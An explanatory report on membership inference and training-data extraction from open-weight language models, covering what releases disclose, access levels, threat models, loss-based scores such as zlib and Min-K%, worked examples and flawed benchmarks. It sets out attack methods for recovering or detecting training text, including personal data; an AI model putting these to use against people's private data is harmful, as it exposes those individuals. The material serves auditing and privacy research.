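# Inferring a language model's training data from its weights, gradients and losses

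## What an open-weight release contains

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. It computes those probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data. Because the weights are a product of that data, someone who has them can infer some things about it and occasionally recover whole passages of text.

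Research on this problem in large language models began with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published without the dataset. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020; USENIX Security 2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues drew 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, ranked them by several measures of unusually high model confidence, and checked 1,800. Of these, 604 contained verbatim training text, including people's names, phone numbers and addresses. They searched the web for matches, then asked OpenAI to check the samples against the dataset, which nobody outside the company had. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo.

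People ask what a model trained on for several reasons. The oldest is privacy, which covers public information as well as secrets. One person in the GPT-2 study had posted contact details online for a software project, and the model could repeat them in any context. Copyright is now the most litigated reason. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted dozens of pending lawsuits, some of which depend on whether the model itself contains a copy of a book. Researchers worry about benchmark contamination, where test questions in the training data inflate a model's scores. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found none that fully reported the overlap between training data and tests. Companies want to protect trade secrets. Carlini and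 colleagues give the hypothetical case of an unannounced product whose name recurs throughout a firm's private documents.

### What developers publish and what they keep

A usable release needs the weights and a description of the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. It also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes, and, for a chatbot, the chat template, which marks where each message starts and who wrote it. Anything else is optional, and developers can differ widely in how much they include, as with gpt-oss, a pair of models from OpenAI, and OLMo 2, a family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2).

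| Item | gpt-oss | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, tokenizer, chat template | Yes | Yes |
| Base model (before fine-tuning) | Apparently not | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None listed | At least every 1,000 training steps |
| Training code and logs | No | Yes |
| Training data | A short description | Yes, for each stage |

OpenAI describes the gpt-oss training data only briefly. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, coding and general knowledge, which the company filtered to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* adds that the text was mostly English. Outsiders have since looked for further clues in the weights. OpenAI also seems not to have released the base model, since the link for base weights in the European Open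 Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry leads to the same files as the finished model. Within two weeks of the release, the researcher Jack Morris had reworked the smaller model into an imitation of a base model, as VentureBeat reported in *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*.

This level of secrecy is normal. Of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit by Islam and Zaman, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five met the criterion for explaining how the developer had acquired it, and only two met the criterion for describing its mix of languages. None supplied the training code or enough to replicate the data. All 14 releases in the audit's open-source group supplied both, partly because the availability of data and code helped determine which releases were in that group. Disclosure is not improving. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues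 (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

A method that claims to detect training data needs to be tested on a model whose training data is known, which fully open models make possible. OLMo 2 is one of the few such models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a more recent example. The published data can still differ from the data used in training. After training one version of Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, AI2 replaced some redacted PDF documents in the published data with a placeholder, according to *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026). A researcher who treated that download as the exact training set would wrongly label those documents as unseen.

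### Tokens, loss and gradients

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine." A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Here there are plausibly six: the five words and the full stop. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. At each position the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Suppose that it gives the actual tokens these (invented) probabilities:

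| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| leaves | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| at | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| nine | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The opening "The" has no token before it, so this calculation leaves it out. The per-example loss is the average of the right-hand column, about 2.90. In symbols, for $n$ scored tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

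A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$ (about 18 here) and ranks texts in the same order. Averaging rather than adding makes texts of different lengths comparable.

Suppose that this ferry's timetable appeared hundreds of times in the training data, and that the model now gives "nine" a probability of 0.9. The loss drops to about 2.32, entirely because "nine" has become easier to predict. Evidence of training tends to come from words like this one, which nobody could guess from a general knowledge of English.

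Training produces such changes by means of gradients. For a given text, the gradient records how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased very slightly. It has one entry per weight, so for the smaller gpt-oss model it is a list of 20.9 billion numbers. A training step moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

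The calculation is easiest to follow at the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. For the loss at the position of "nine", the gradient with respect to the score of "nine" is its probability minus one, or −0.95. For every other token, it is that token's probability. The training step therefore raises the score of "nine" and lowers all the others. Only the correct token has a negative entry in the gradient, so the gradient carries direct information about the text. Once the probability of "nine" has reached 0.9, its entry is only −0.1, so a text that the model has learned well produces a smaller gradient.

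Anyone with the weights can compute the loss and gradient of any text they choose. The download does not include the gradients that the developer computed during training, each of which combined many texts. It usually also omits the optimizer state, which is the information the training software keeps from earlier steps to compute the next update. In the common Adam method, this consists of two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The optimizer state therefore holds twice as many numbers as the model, as *LLMTailor* (2026) explains, and a developer needs it to resume an interrupted run smoothly. It is also, in principle, an imprecise record of the latest training batches. *LLM360* (2023), a proposal for fuller releases, lists optimizer states separately from intermediate weights, and many releases contain neither. AI2's *OLMo* repository offers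 OLMo 2 checkpoints but does not specify whether they include the optimizer state.

### Training in stages

Developers train a model in several stages, each with its own data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for OLMo 2.

Pre-training comes first and takes at least 90% of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token across a mostly unselective collection, in this case 3.9 trillion tokens from about 3 billion documents, roughly 95% of it web pages. A shorter "mid-training" stage then produces the base model by training on better web pages, encyclopedia articles, academic papers and synthetic mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter version, AI2 ran this stage three times on 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

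Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant with far less data. OLMo 2 first trained on 939,104 prompts with model answers. It then trained on about 367,000 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response, written by a pool of other models and rated by GPT-4o. In this report, a fine-tuned model is any model trained further on a smaller dataset in this way.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and a program rewards it if the answer is right. For OLMo 2, the problems were mostly mathematics with known solutions. The model learns largely from its own writing at this stage, so the developer supplies questions and answer keys rather than passages to imitate. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, using methods similar to those for its o3 model, but published only the final model.

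An auditor who asks whether a model trained on a dataset therefore has to say which stage of training the question concerns. OLMo 2's mid-training mix and its later reinforcement learning both included the training questions of GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics, but those questions are not listed as a source for pre-training.

### Membership inference, extraction and memorization

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in a database. In the ferry example, the auditor already has all five words of the sentence and wants to know only whether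 it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues call membership inference the least revealing kind of privacy attack, although a positive answer can still reveal a lot if the dataset is, for example, a clinic's records.

Extraction means getting the model to output training text that it has memorized. The auditor might type "The ferry leaves at" and see whether the model adds "nine". An attacker who has never seen the timetable could learn the departure time the same way. Asking the model to repeat a sentence from the prompt doesn't count as extraction, because the model can do that without having trained on the sentence.

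A model has memorized a specific training text if its weights encode that text. The evidence is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with "Thursday" is not evidence that a model memorized any particular document. Because extraction is only one way to demonstrate memorization, Cooper and colleagues define memorization more broadly, to cover any exact or near-exact text that someone could reconstruct by examining the model by any means.

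A text can be in the training data and leave almost no trace in the model, and Cooper and colleagues note that there is no evidence that models memorize most of their training data. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that it was absent, especially since a different prompt might have worked. Extracting a passage shows that some copy of it was in the data, but that copy may have been only a quotation on someone else's web page. This matters to a rights-holder who wants to prove that the developer used a particular file.

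A model can memorize specific passages even when its average loss on training data is close to its loss on new text. Carlini and colleagues extracted long random identifiers from GPT-2 that occurred in just one training document, although the model's loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on new text. Many people had taken small gaps of this kind to mean that large models memorize almost nothing.

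### Measuring how often a test is right

A membership test gives each text a score, and the auditor flags every text that scores beyond some threshold. Suppose that the auditor tries a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of a model whose data is public:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

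Precision is the chance that a flagged text really is a member, and it differs from both rates. In the table it is 300 out of 350, or 86%. If the auditor ran the same test on 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, it would flag 300 members and 5,000 non-members, and precision would fall below 6%. Carlini and colleagues use "true positive rate" for the 33.5% of their 1,800 candidates that proved to be training text, but by the definitions here that figure is a precision.

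AUC is the area under the curve that plots a test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Suppose three members have losses of 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, three non-members have losses of 2.5, 2.8 and 3.1, and a lower loss counts as a higher score. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Because AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag half of all non-members, two tests with the same AUC can detect very different shares of members at the low false-positive rates that an accusation against a developer would require.

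## What each level of access allows

A publisher that can only chat with a model and a regulator that has its weights may ask the same question about the training data, but the regulator has many more ways to answer it. Security researchers describe these differences in a threat model, a statement of what an adversary has and is trying to do. "Adversary" here means anyone who probes the model, including an auditor working with the developer's consent.

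### Writing a threat model

A threat model for training data must specify what the adversary holds, what they already know, what they want to learn, and what counts as success. Two published examples specify these very differently. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, imagine a company that fine-tunes a public model on private data and posts the result online. The company uses LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, imagine an adversary who can only read a model's replies.

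| | Ran and colleagues | Zhu and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The fine-tuned weights and the public model they came from | The model's replies, within limits on cost and speed |
| Already knows | The full text of a record, but not the training settings or even the subject of the dataset | A name and a few related facts |
| Wants to learn | Whether that record was in the fine-tuning data | Whether any information about that person or organization was in the training data |
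| Success | AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 on Llama-2, depending on the dataset | AUC of up to 0.97 for people, lower for organizations |

Many documents may mention the same person, so it is easier to tell whether a person appears in the training data than whether a single record does. The higher AUC on the right therefore doesn't mean that replies reveal more than weights. The theory behind Zhu and Yang's method assumes that a model never produces a correct fact about someone absent from its training data, but a model could guess a likely nationality from a name alone.

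Some adversaries want to learn about the dataset as a whole. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of finding what fraction of the training records have some sensitive attribute. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead try to find public text that trains a model about as well as the secret data did. Such a substitute might help a competitor, but it would be useless to a rights-holder because it need not contain any of the original texts.

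Prior knowledge of the training data can matter as much as access to the model. In *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues built a strong membership test for the Pythia models, but they trained it on 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members (about 1,000 turned out to be enough). They note that an adversary can often guess some members, since many models train on Wikipedia. Texts that were certainly not in the training data are harder to find.

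The usual labels for access don't have consistent meanings. Wang and colleagues count access to losses as "black-box", while *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) classes access to per-token scores as "gray-box". NIST reserves "white-box" for someone who also knows the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the weights has "gray-box" access. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the "grey-box" adversary doesn't have the weights, but knows the fine-tuning procedure and the dataset's size. An audit should therefore list what the auditor had access to, whatever label it uses.

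### From text output to earlier checkpoints

| What the adversary holds | What it adds | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Extraction by prompting; rough estimates of probability from repeated samples | Exact probabilities |
| Token probabilities or losses | The exact loss of any text they supply | Gradients, and control over the model |
| Full weights | Gradients for any text they supply; free choice of prompt format and sampling rule; further training; unlimited private queries | The model as it was before it saw the data |
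| Weights plus the base model or earlier checkpoints | A before-and-after comparison for any text; the total change in every weight | The separate training updates |
| Gradients observed while training runs | Information computed directly from the secret texts | Updates from steps they did not observe |

Someone with access only to a model's text output can't see the probability the model assigns to a passage. They can estimate it by sampling repeatedly, but an unlikely passage takes many more samples. PETAL, a workaround described by Zhu and Yang, measures how close in meaning the model's output is to the real text at each token. It then converts that closeness into an estimated probability, using a relationship learned on a different model whose probabilities are visible. The 2026 paper on *Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports detecting, on average, 42% of the passages that were in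 commercial models' training data, at a 5% false-positive rate.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that a text-only test matched or outperformed leading tests with fuller access. Those tests may be weak comparisons, because Ran and colleagues note that the standard tests do little better than guessing on pre-training data when researchers choose members and non-members fairly.

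An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute the exact loss of a text from a single query. It isn't clear how many commercial services still allow this. In 2024 Wang and colleagues wrote that standard interfaces offered loss access. A year later Ran and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's interface nor Hugging Face's hosted service returned what loss-based tests need. An auditor of a closed model may therefore have only the text the model generates, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute every probability.

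Partial probabilities can be enough to compute some of a model's gradients. Wang and colleagues used a known technique to reconstruct a model's last layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates, from the highest token probabilities at each position. They could then compute gradients for that layer without having the weights. The resulting membership test reached an AUC of up to 0.69. Their tests with full weights reached more than 0.7 and were also much better at low false-positive rates.

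Full weights change the practical situation in several ways:

- The adversary can run as many queries as their hardware allows, and the developer has no log of them.
- They can drop the chat template and prompt the model with raw text, or always take the most probable token instead of sampling.
- They can train the model further, as Jack Morris did with gpt-oss.
- The developer cannot recall the copies, and loses defences such as rate limits and output filters.

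As membership inference methods improve, an audit that was reassuring when a model was released can give very different results two years later, even though the weights haven't changed. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared their new test with a 2024 method on the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-2. At a 1% false-positive rate, the older method identified 17.5% of the training examples and the new one identified 66.3%.

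It is less settled whether weights improve a membership test beyond what the loss provides. There was an earlier proof that the loss is enough, but Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that it relies on assumptions that ordinary training does not meet. They demonstrated a benefit from the weights only in simple settings. They also note that an auditor who has the training environment or data can use it to better estimate what an outsider could infer. A regulator who can demand such access therefore has good reason to do so.

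The base model helps because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose that two sentences both have a loss of 2.3 under a fine-tuned model. Under the base model, the first had a loss of 2.4 and the second 3.5. The first was always predictable, while the second became much easier during fine-tuning, which suggests that it, or something like it, was in the fine-tuning data. Ilić and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and the averages over those nine combinations show how much the comparison is worth:

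| What the test uses | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the fine-tuned model | 0.65 | 2.5% |
| Loss compared with the base model's | 0.78 | 5.1% |
| Token-by-token comparison with the base model | 0.90 | 37.2% |

The token-by-token test uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, and measures whether fine-tuning mostly raised or lowered the probability of the correct tokens. Wang and colleagues got nearly perfect results from the simpler ratio of the two losses, but they fine-tuned on only 1,000 texts, while the later experiments used 10,000 short ones. That may explain much of the difference in results.

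A LoRA release always lets an adversary compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, because the added weights don't work without the public model. The gpt-oss release apparently doesn't allow this, since OpenAI seems not to have released the base model. For questions about pre-training, the base model can't serve as the earlier model in the comparison, because it has already been trained on the data. An auditor would need checkpoints from earlier in pre-training, like those AI2 published for OLMo 2.

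### Gradients computed and gradients observed

*LeakBoost* (2026) describes a membership attack that uses a model's full weights. It assumes the attacker can run any computation through the model, forwards or backwards, but never sees the training set. The attacker can therefore compute gradients for texts they already have, but this does not give them the gradients the developer computed on the secret data.

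The adversary can compute the gradient $\nabla L(x;\theta)$ at the released weights $\theta$ for any text $x$ they choose. At step $t$ of training, the developer computed $\nabla L(x^*;\theta_t)$, where $x^*$ was a secret text and $\theta_t$ the weights at that step. The adversary doesn't have $x^*$, and they don't have $\theta_t$ unless the developer published that checkpoint.

In the earlier example, "The ferry leaves at nine", an adversary who has the weights and suspects that the last word was "nine" can compute the gradient for that word. They can do the same for "eight" or "ten", and each calculation gives a valid gradient for the word they supplied. The size of the gradient may hint at which version the model trained on, but the adversary can compare only the words they thought to try.

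Someone who observes the gradient from a training step on a single prediction can identify the correct token without guessing. Only that token's score has a negative gradient, so the gradient for its row of weights in the last layer points in the opposite direction from every other row's. Real training gradients combine many predictions from many texts, which makes recovery harder, but gradient inversion can still sometimes recover the text.

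Few people can observe training gradients. The main case is federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Hospitals might do this to avoid pooling their records. Whoever runs the server can see the updates computed from each hospital's data. When a single developer does all the training, an insider might also see gradients, but someone who downloads the finished model does not. An attack that recovers text from training gradients therefore isn't evidence that anyone could recover it from openly released weights.

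Having the base model as well comes closer. With the simplest form of gradient descent, the difference between the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$ and the base weights $\theta_0$ is the sum of all the training steps:

$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = -\sum_t \eta_t g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. The adversary knows the total but not the individual terms, and an optimizer such as Adam makes the relationship less direct. Morris, Yin and colleagues use this total as a target. They compute gradients for public texts and select those that would together push the base model towards the fine-tuned one. They have to start from public texts because they can't compute gradients for data they don't hold.

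### How much the weights can hold

The size of a model also limits what anyone can recover from it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models built like GPT-2 can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with up to about 20 million parameters, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing it down took $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorizing it. If the trained model gives a string probability $p$, the number of bits it has memorized is

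$$704 - (-\log_2 p).$$

The second term is the string's length when compressed with the model's help. A perfectly memorized string has $p = 1$ and counts for all 704 bits. The researchers added up the bits for each dataset, increasing the dataset size until the total stopped rising, and then divided the maximum by the number of parameters.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

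$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ GB}.$$

Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of English per token, that is 60 TB of text, or about 17,000 times what the weights could store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give a figure of about 7 TB for the same tokens, which would require heavy compression and is still about 1,900 times what the weights could store.

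The figure of 3.6 is an estimate. The researchers call their measurements a lower bound because training may not find the weights that would store the most. Other methods give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different experimental setup. For LoRA, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites evidence that capacity depends on all the stored weights. The hard limit is the size of the file. At the common 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, which is still far too small to hold its training data.

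Capacity is less of a constraint for fine-tuning data, which often takes up less than 1 GB, as Morris, Yin and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 texts totaling about 441,000 tokens, or less than 2 MB. After one pass through the texts, the model almost never produced the correct continuation when the researchers prompted it with 50 tokens from a text and chose the likeliest of 20 attempts. After four passes, they recovered the next 50 tokens exactly in 90% of cases. The model had ample capacity throughout, and only the number of passes changed.

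A particular pre-training text may be recoverable even though the model's average capacity per token is tiny. If the 8-billion-parameter model divided its capacity evenly, each training token would get about 0.002 bits, and nobody could recover anything. But models divide their capacity unevenly, and a text that appears many times in the data, or is very unusual, may take up far more than its share. The model's total capacity of 3.6 GB could hold about 7,000 novels of half a megabyte each, although a real model also needs capacity for general knowledge.

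Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could memorize. They had removed all duplicates, so repetition could not explain what the model retained. The dataset accidentally included a few passages in other languages, and these made up most of the most memorized texts. One was a line of Japanese, which the model reproduced in full when given only its first token.

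Membership inference requires a model to have stored even less of its training data than extraction does, because the answer is only yes or no. On some of the same researchers' small models, a loss-based test had an F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate) of 0.97, while extraction recovered nothing.

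## Testing for membership with per-example losses

Most membership tests start from the per-example loss. Running one takes four steps:

1. Gather the candidate texts and a set of matched controls, which are texts that were certainly not in the training data but resemble the candidates in source, style and length.
2. Compute a score for every text, such as its loss.
3. Use half of the controls to set a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, this is the score that only 1% of them pass.
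4. Apply the threshold to the other half, to check the false-positive rate, and then to the candidates. Report the error rates and the number of texts behind each.

Measuring a low rate accurately takes many texts. If 10 out of 1,000 controls pass the threshold, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The true-positive rate is even harder to measure because it requires known members, so an auditor usually has to use the rate measured on a model whose training data is public.

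### The main scores

In this table, $L(x)$ is the per-example loss of text $x$, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual token at position $t$.

| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | $L(x)$ | Nothing |
| zlib | $L(x)/z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the text's size after compression | Repetitive text |
| Second model | $L(x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x)$, where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the other model's loss | Text that any model would find easy |
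| Min-K% | Average of the lowest K% of the values $\log p_t$ | Easy words that dilute the average |
| Min-K%++ | Average of the lowest K% of the values $(\log p_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ | Positions where many words would fit |
| Neighbours | $L(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_i)$, where the $\tilde{x}_i$ are slightly altered copies | The difficulty of the content and style |

For the two Min-K% scores, a high value suggests membership. For the other four, a low value does.

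Short, simple or repetitive sentences get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, and this effect is usually much larger than the effect of training. A strict threshold on the raw loss therefore mostly selects such sentences. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 60,000 news summaries and held back another 60,000 as non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the raw loss identified 3.5% of the members. At a 0.1% rate, it identified 0.1%, the same as guessing.

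The zlib score, which Carlini and colleagues used in their GPT-2 study, divides a text's loss by $z(x)$, its size after compression with the zlib library. A page that repeats one phrase has a low loss, but it also compresses to a small size, so its score is no longer suspiciously low. Because the loss is an average per token and the compressed size is a total, a long text gets a lower score than a short one of the same difficulty. An auditor who uses the score should therefore compare texts of similar length.

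Subtracting a second model's loss on the same text is a more direct correction, provided that model hasn't trained on the text. For a fine-tuned model, the base model is the natural choice. For pre-training data, researchers have often used a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia when testing the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The smaller model has usually seen the same data but memorizes less of it, so the subtraction removes only part of the evidence of membership.

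Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which needs no second model. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score uses only the K% of words in the text with the lowest probability. They tried several values of K on one model, found that 20 worked best, and used it throughout. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to misclassify an unseen text as training data if it is made up entirely of common words, because it contains no unlikely ones.

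Min-K%++ also takes account of the other words that the model considered. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, give the definition. At each position, $\mu_t$ is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the correct word has a probability of 0.05 in two different places:

- In the first place, the model gives 0.9 to one wrong word and 0.05 to another. The correct word scores −3.
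- In the second, the model gives 0.05 to each of ten words, including the correct one, and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The correct word scores +1.

Min-K%++ counts a low-probability word heavily against membership when the model was confident of a different word, but not when the model spread its probability over many words. It needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so it is best suited to open-weight models.

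Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, make a similar correction by subtracting half of the entropy from the loss at each position. The entropy measures how uncertain the model was and equals $-\mu_t$. In the two places above, the loss of 3.00 becomes 2.80 in the first and 1.10 in the second. They also skip any token that has already occurred in the text, since repeated words are easy to predict.

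Comparing a text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies, called neighbours, avoids the need for another model of the same kind. Mattern and colleagues used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to make 100 copies of each text with one word replaced by another that fits. A model that was not trained on "The movie was great" should assign about the same probability to "The film was great". If the original has a much lower loss than its copies, the model was probably trained on that exact wording. The replacements have to preserve the meaning, but BERT might replace a blanked-out "great" with "bad". The researchers therefore left the original word in and partly scrambled BERT's internal representation of it.

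On the news summaries, at a 1% false-positive rate, the neighbour method identified 8.3% of members. Subtracting the loss of the ordinary GPT-2 identified 4.2%. Subtracting the loss of a model fine-tuned on other summaries from the same collection identified 18.9%, although an outsider would rarely have such well-matched data. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, no method identified more than 0.3% of members on any of the three datasets. The neighbour method also requires 101 loss calculations per text instead of one, so Kwak and Kim left it out of their tests on the largest Pythia model.

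### A worked example

Suppose that the target model and a second model give these probabilities to the five scored tokens of a text:

| Token | Target model | Loss | Second model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Mean | | 1.59 | | 2.19 |

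The raw loss is 1.59, and the difference between the two models is

$$1.59 - 2.19 = -0.60.$$

With five tokens, Min-40% uses the two least likely:

$$\frac{\log 0.05+\log 0.02}{2}=\frac{-3.00-3.91}{2}\approx-3.45.$$

By comparison, both models give the five tokens in a line of boilerplate probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Its raw loss is 0.80, its Min-40% score is −1.06, and the difference between the two models' losses is zero. Raw loss and Min-40% both rank the boilerplate as more likely to be a member than the first text. Only the difference favours the first text, because the target model did unusually well on two hard words in it.

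Even so, a difference of −0.60 is not enough by itself to suggest that the text was in the training data, because the target model may be better than the second one at predicting hard words in general. The text is worth a closer look if only one matched control in a hundred has a difference that low, but not if the controls also have differences of around −0.60.

This general improvement can be large in fine-tuned models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts. Its average loss per token was 0.393 lower than the base model's on these members, and 0.331 lower on similar texts that were not in its training data. About five-sixths of the drop on members therefore came from the model adapting to the subject.

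The tokens whose loss fell the most during fine-tuning did not help separate members from non-members, because they were mostly the subject's common vocabulary and appeared equally in both groups. The groups differed most clearly on tokens whose loss rose, where the rise was slightly smaller in members. This fits with the success of the test by Ilić and colleagues, which uses only the model's wrong guesses.

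A few extreme tokens can dominate an average loss, so Chen and colleagues replaced the average with a vote. They slide a short window along the text, and each window position counts as one vote for membership if the fine-tuned model has the lower loss there. Over eleven datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of the thirteen existing methods they tried. At a 1% false-positive rate, the vote identified 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

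### When members and non-members differ in date or topic

Those experiments used members and non-members from the same collection. When a model's training data is secret, researchers have had to find non-members elsewhere, and the obvious choice is text written after the model was trained. Shi, Ajith and colleagues built the WikiMIA benchmark this way. Its members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which most models of the time had probably trained on. Its non-members are 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been in those models' training data.

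The labels are reliable, but the two groups also differ in content. A page about 2023 mentions people, products and dates to which an older model assigns low probability, so its loss would be higher than a 2016 page's even if the model had trained on neither. A test that only detects recent news will therefore look like a good membership test.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters with "blind" tests that never query the model. The crudest test looked for dates in each WikiMIA text and classified the text as a member if none was from 2023 or later. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 52.3% of members, while Min-K%++, the best published attack that used a model, identified 43.2%. They also trained a classifier only on which words each text contains, using 80% of the texts. On the remaining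 texts, it identified 94.7% of members at the same false-positive rate.

They found the same problem in all eight datasets they examined, including some whose creators had tried hard to avoid it. Four others show how it arises:

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Books that the model had memorized | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
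| arXiv, all dates | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books from 1850–1910 that the site added before February 2019 | Books from 1850–1910 that it added later | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

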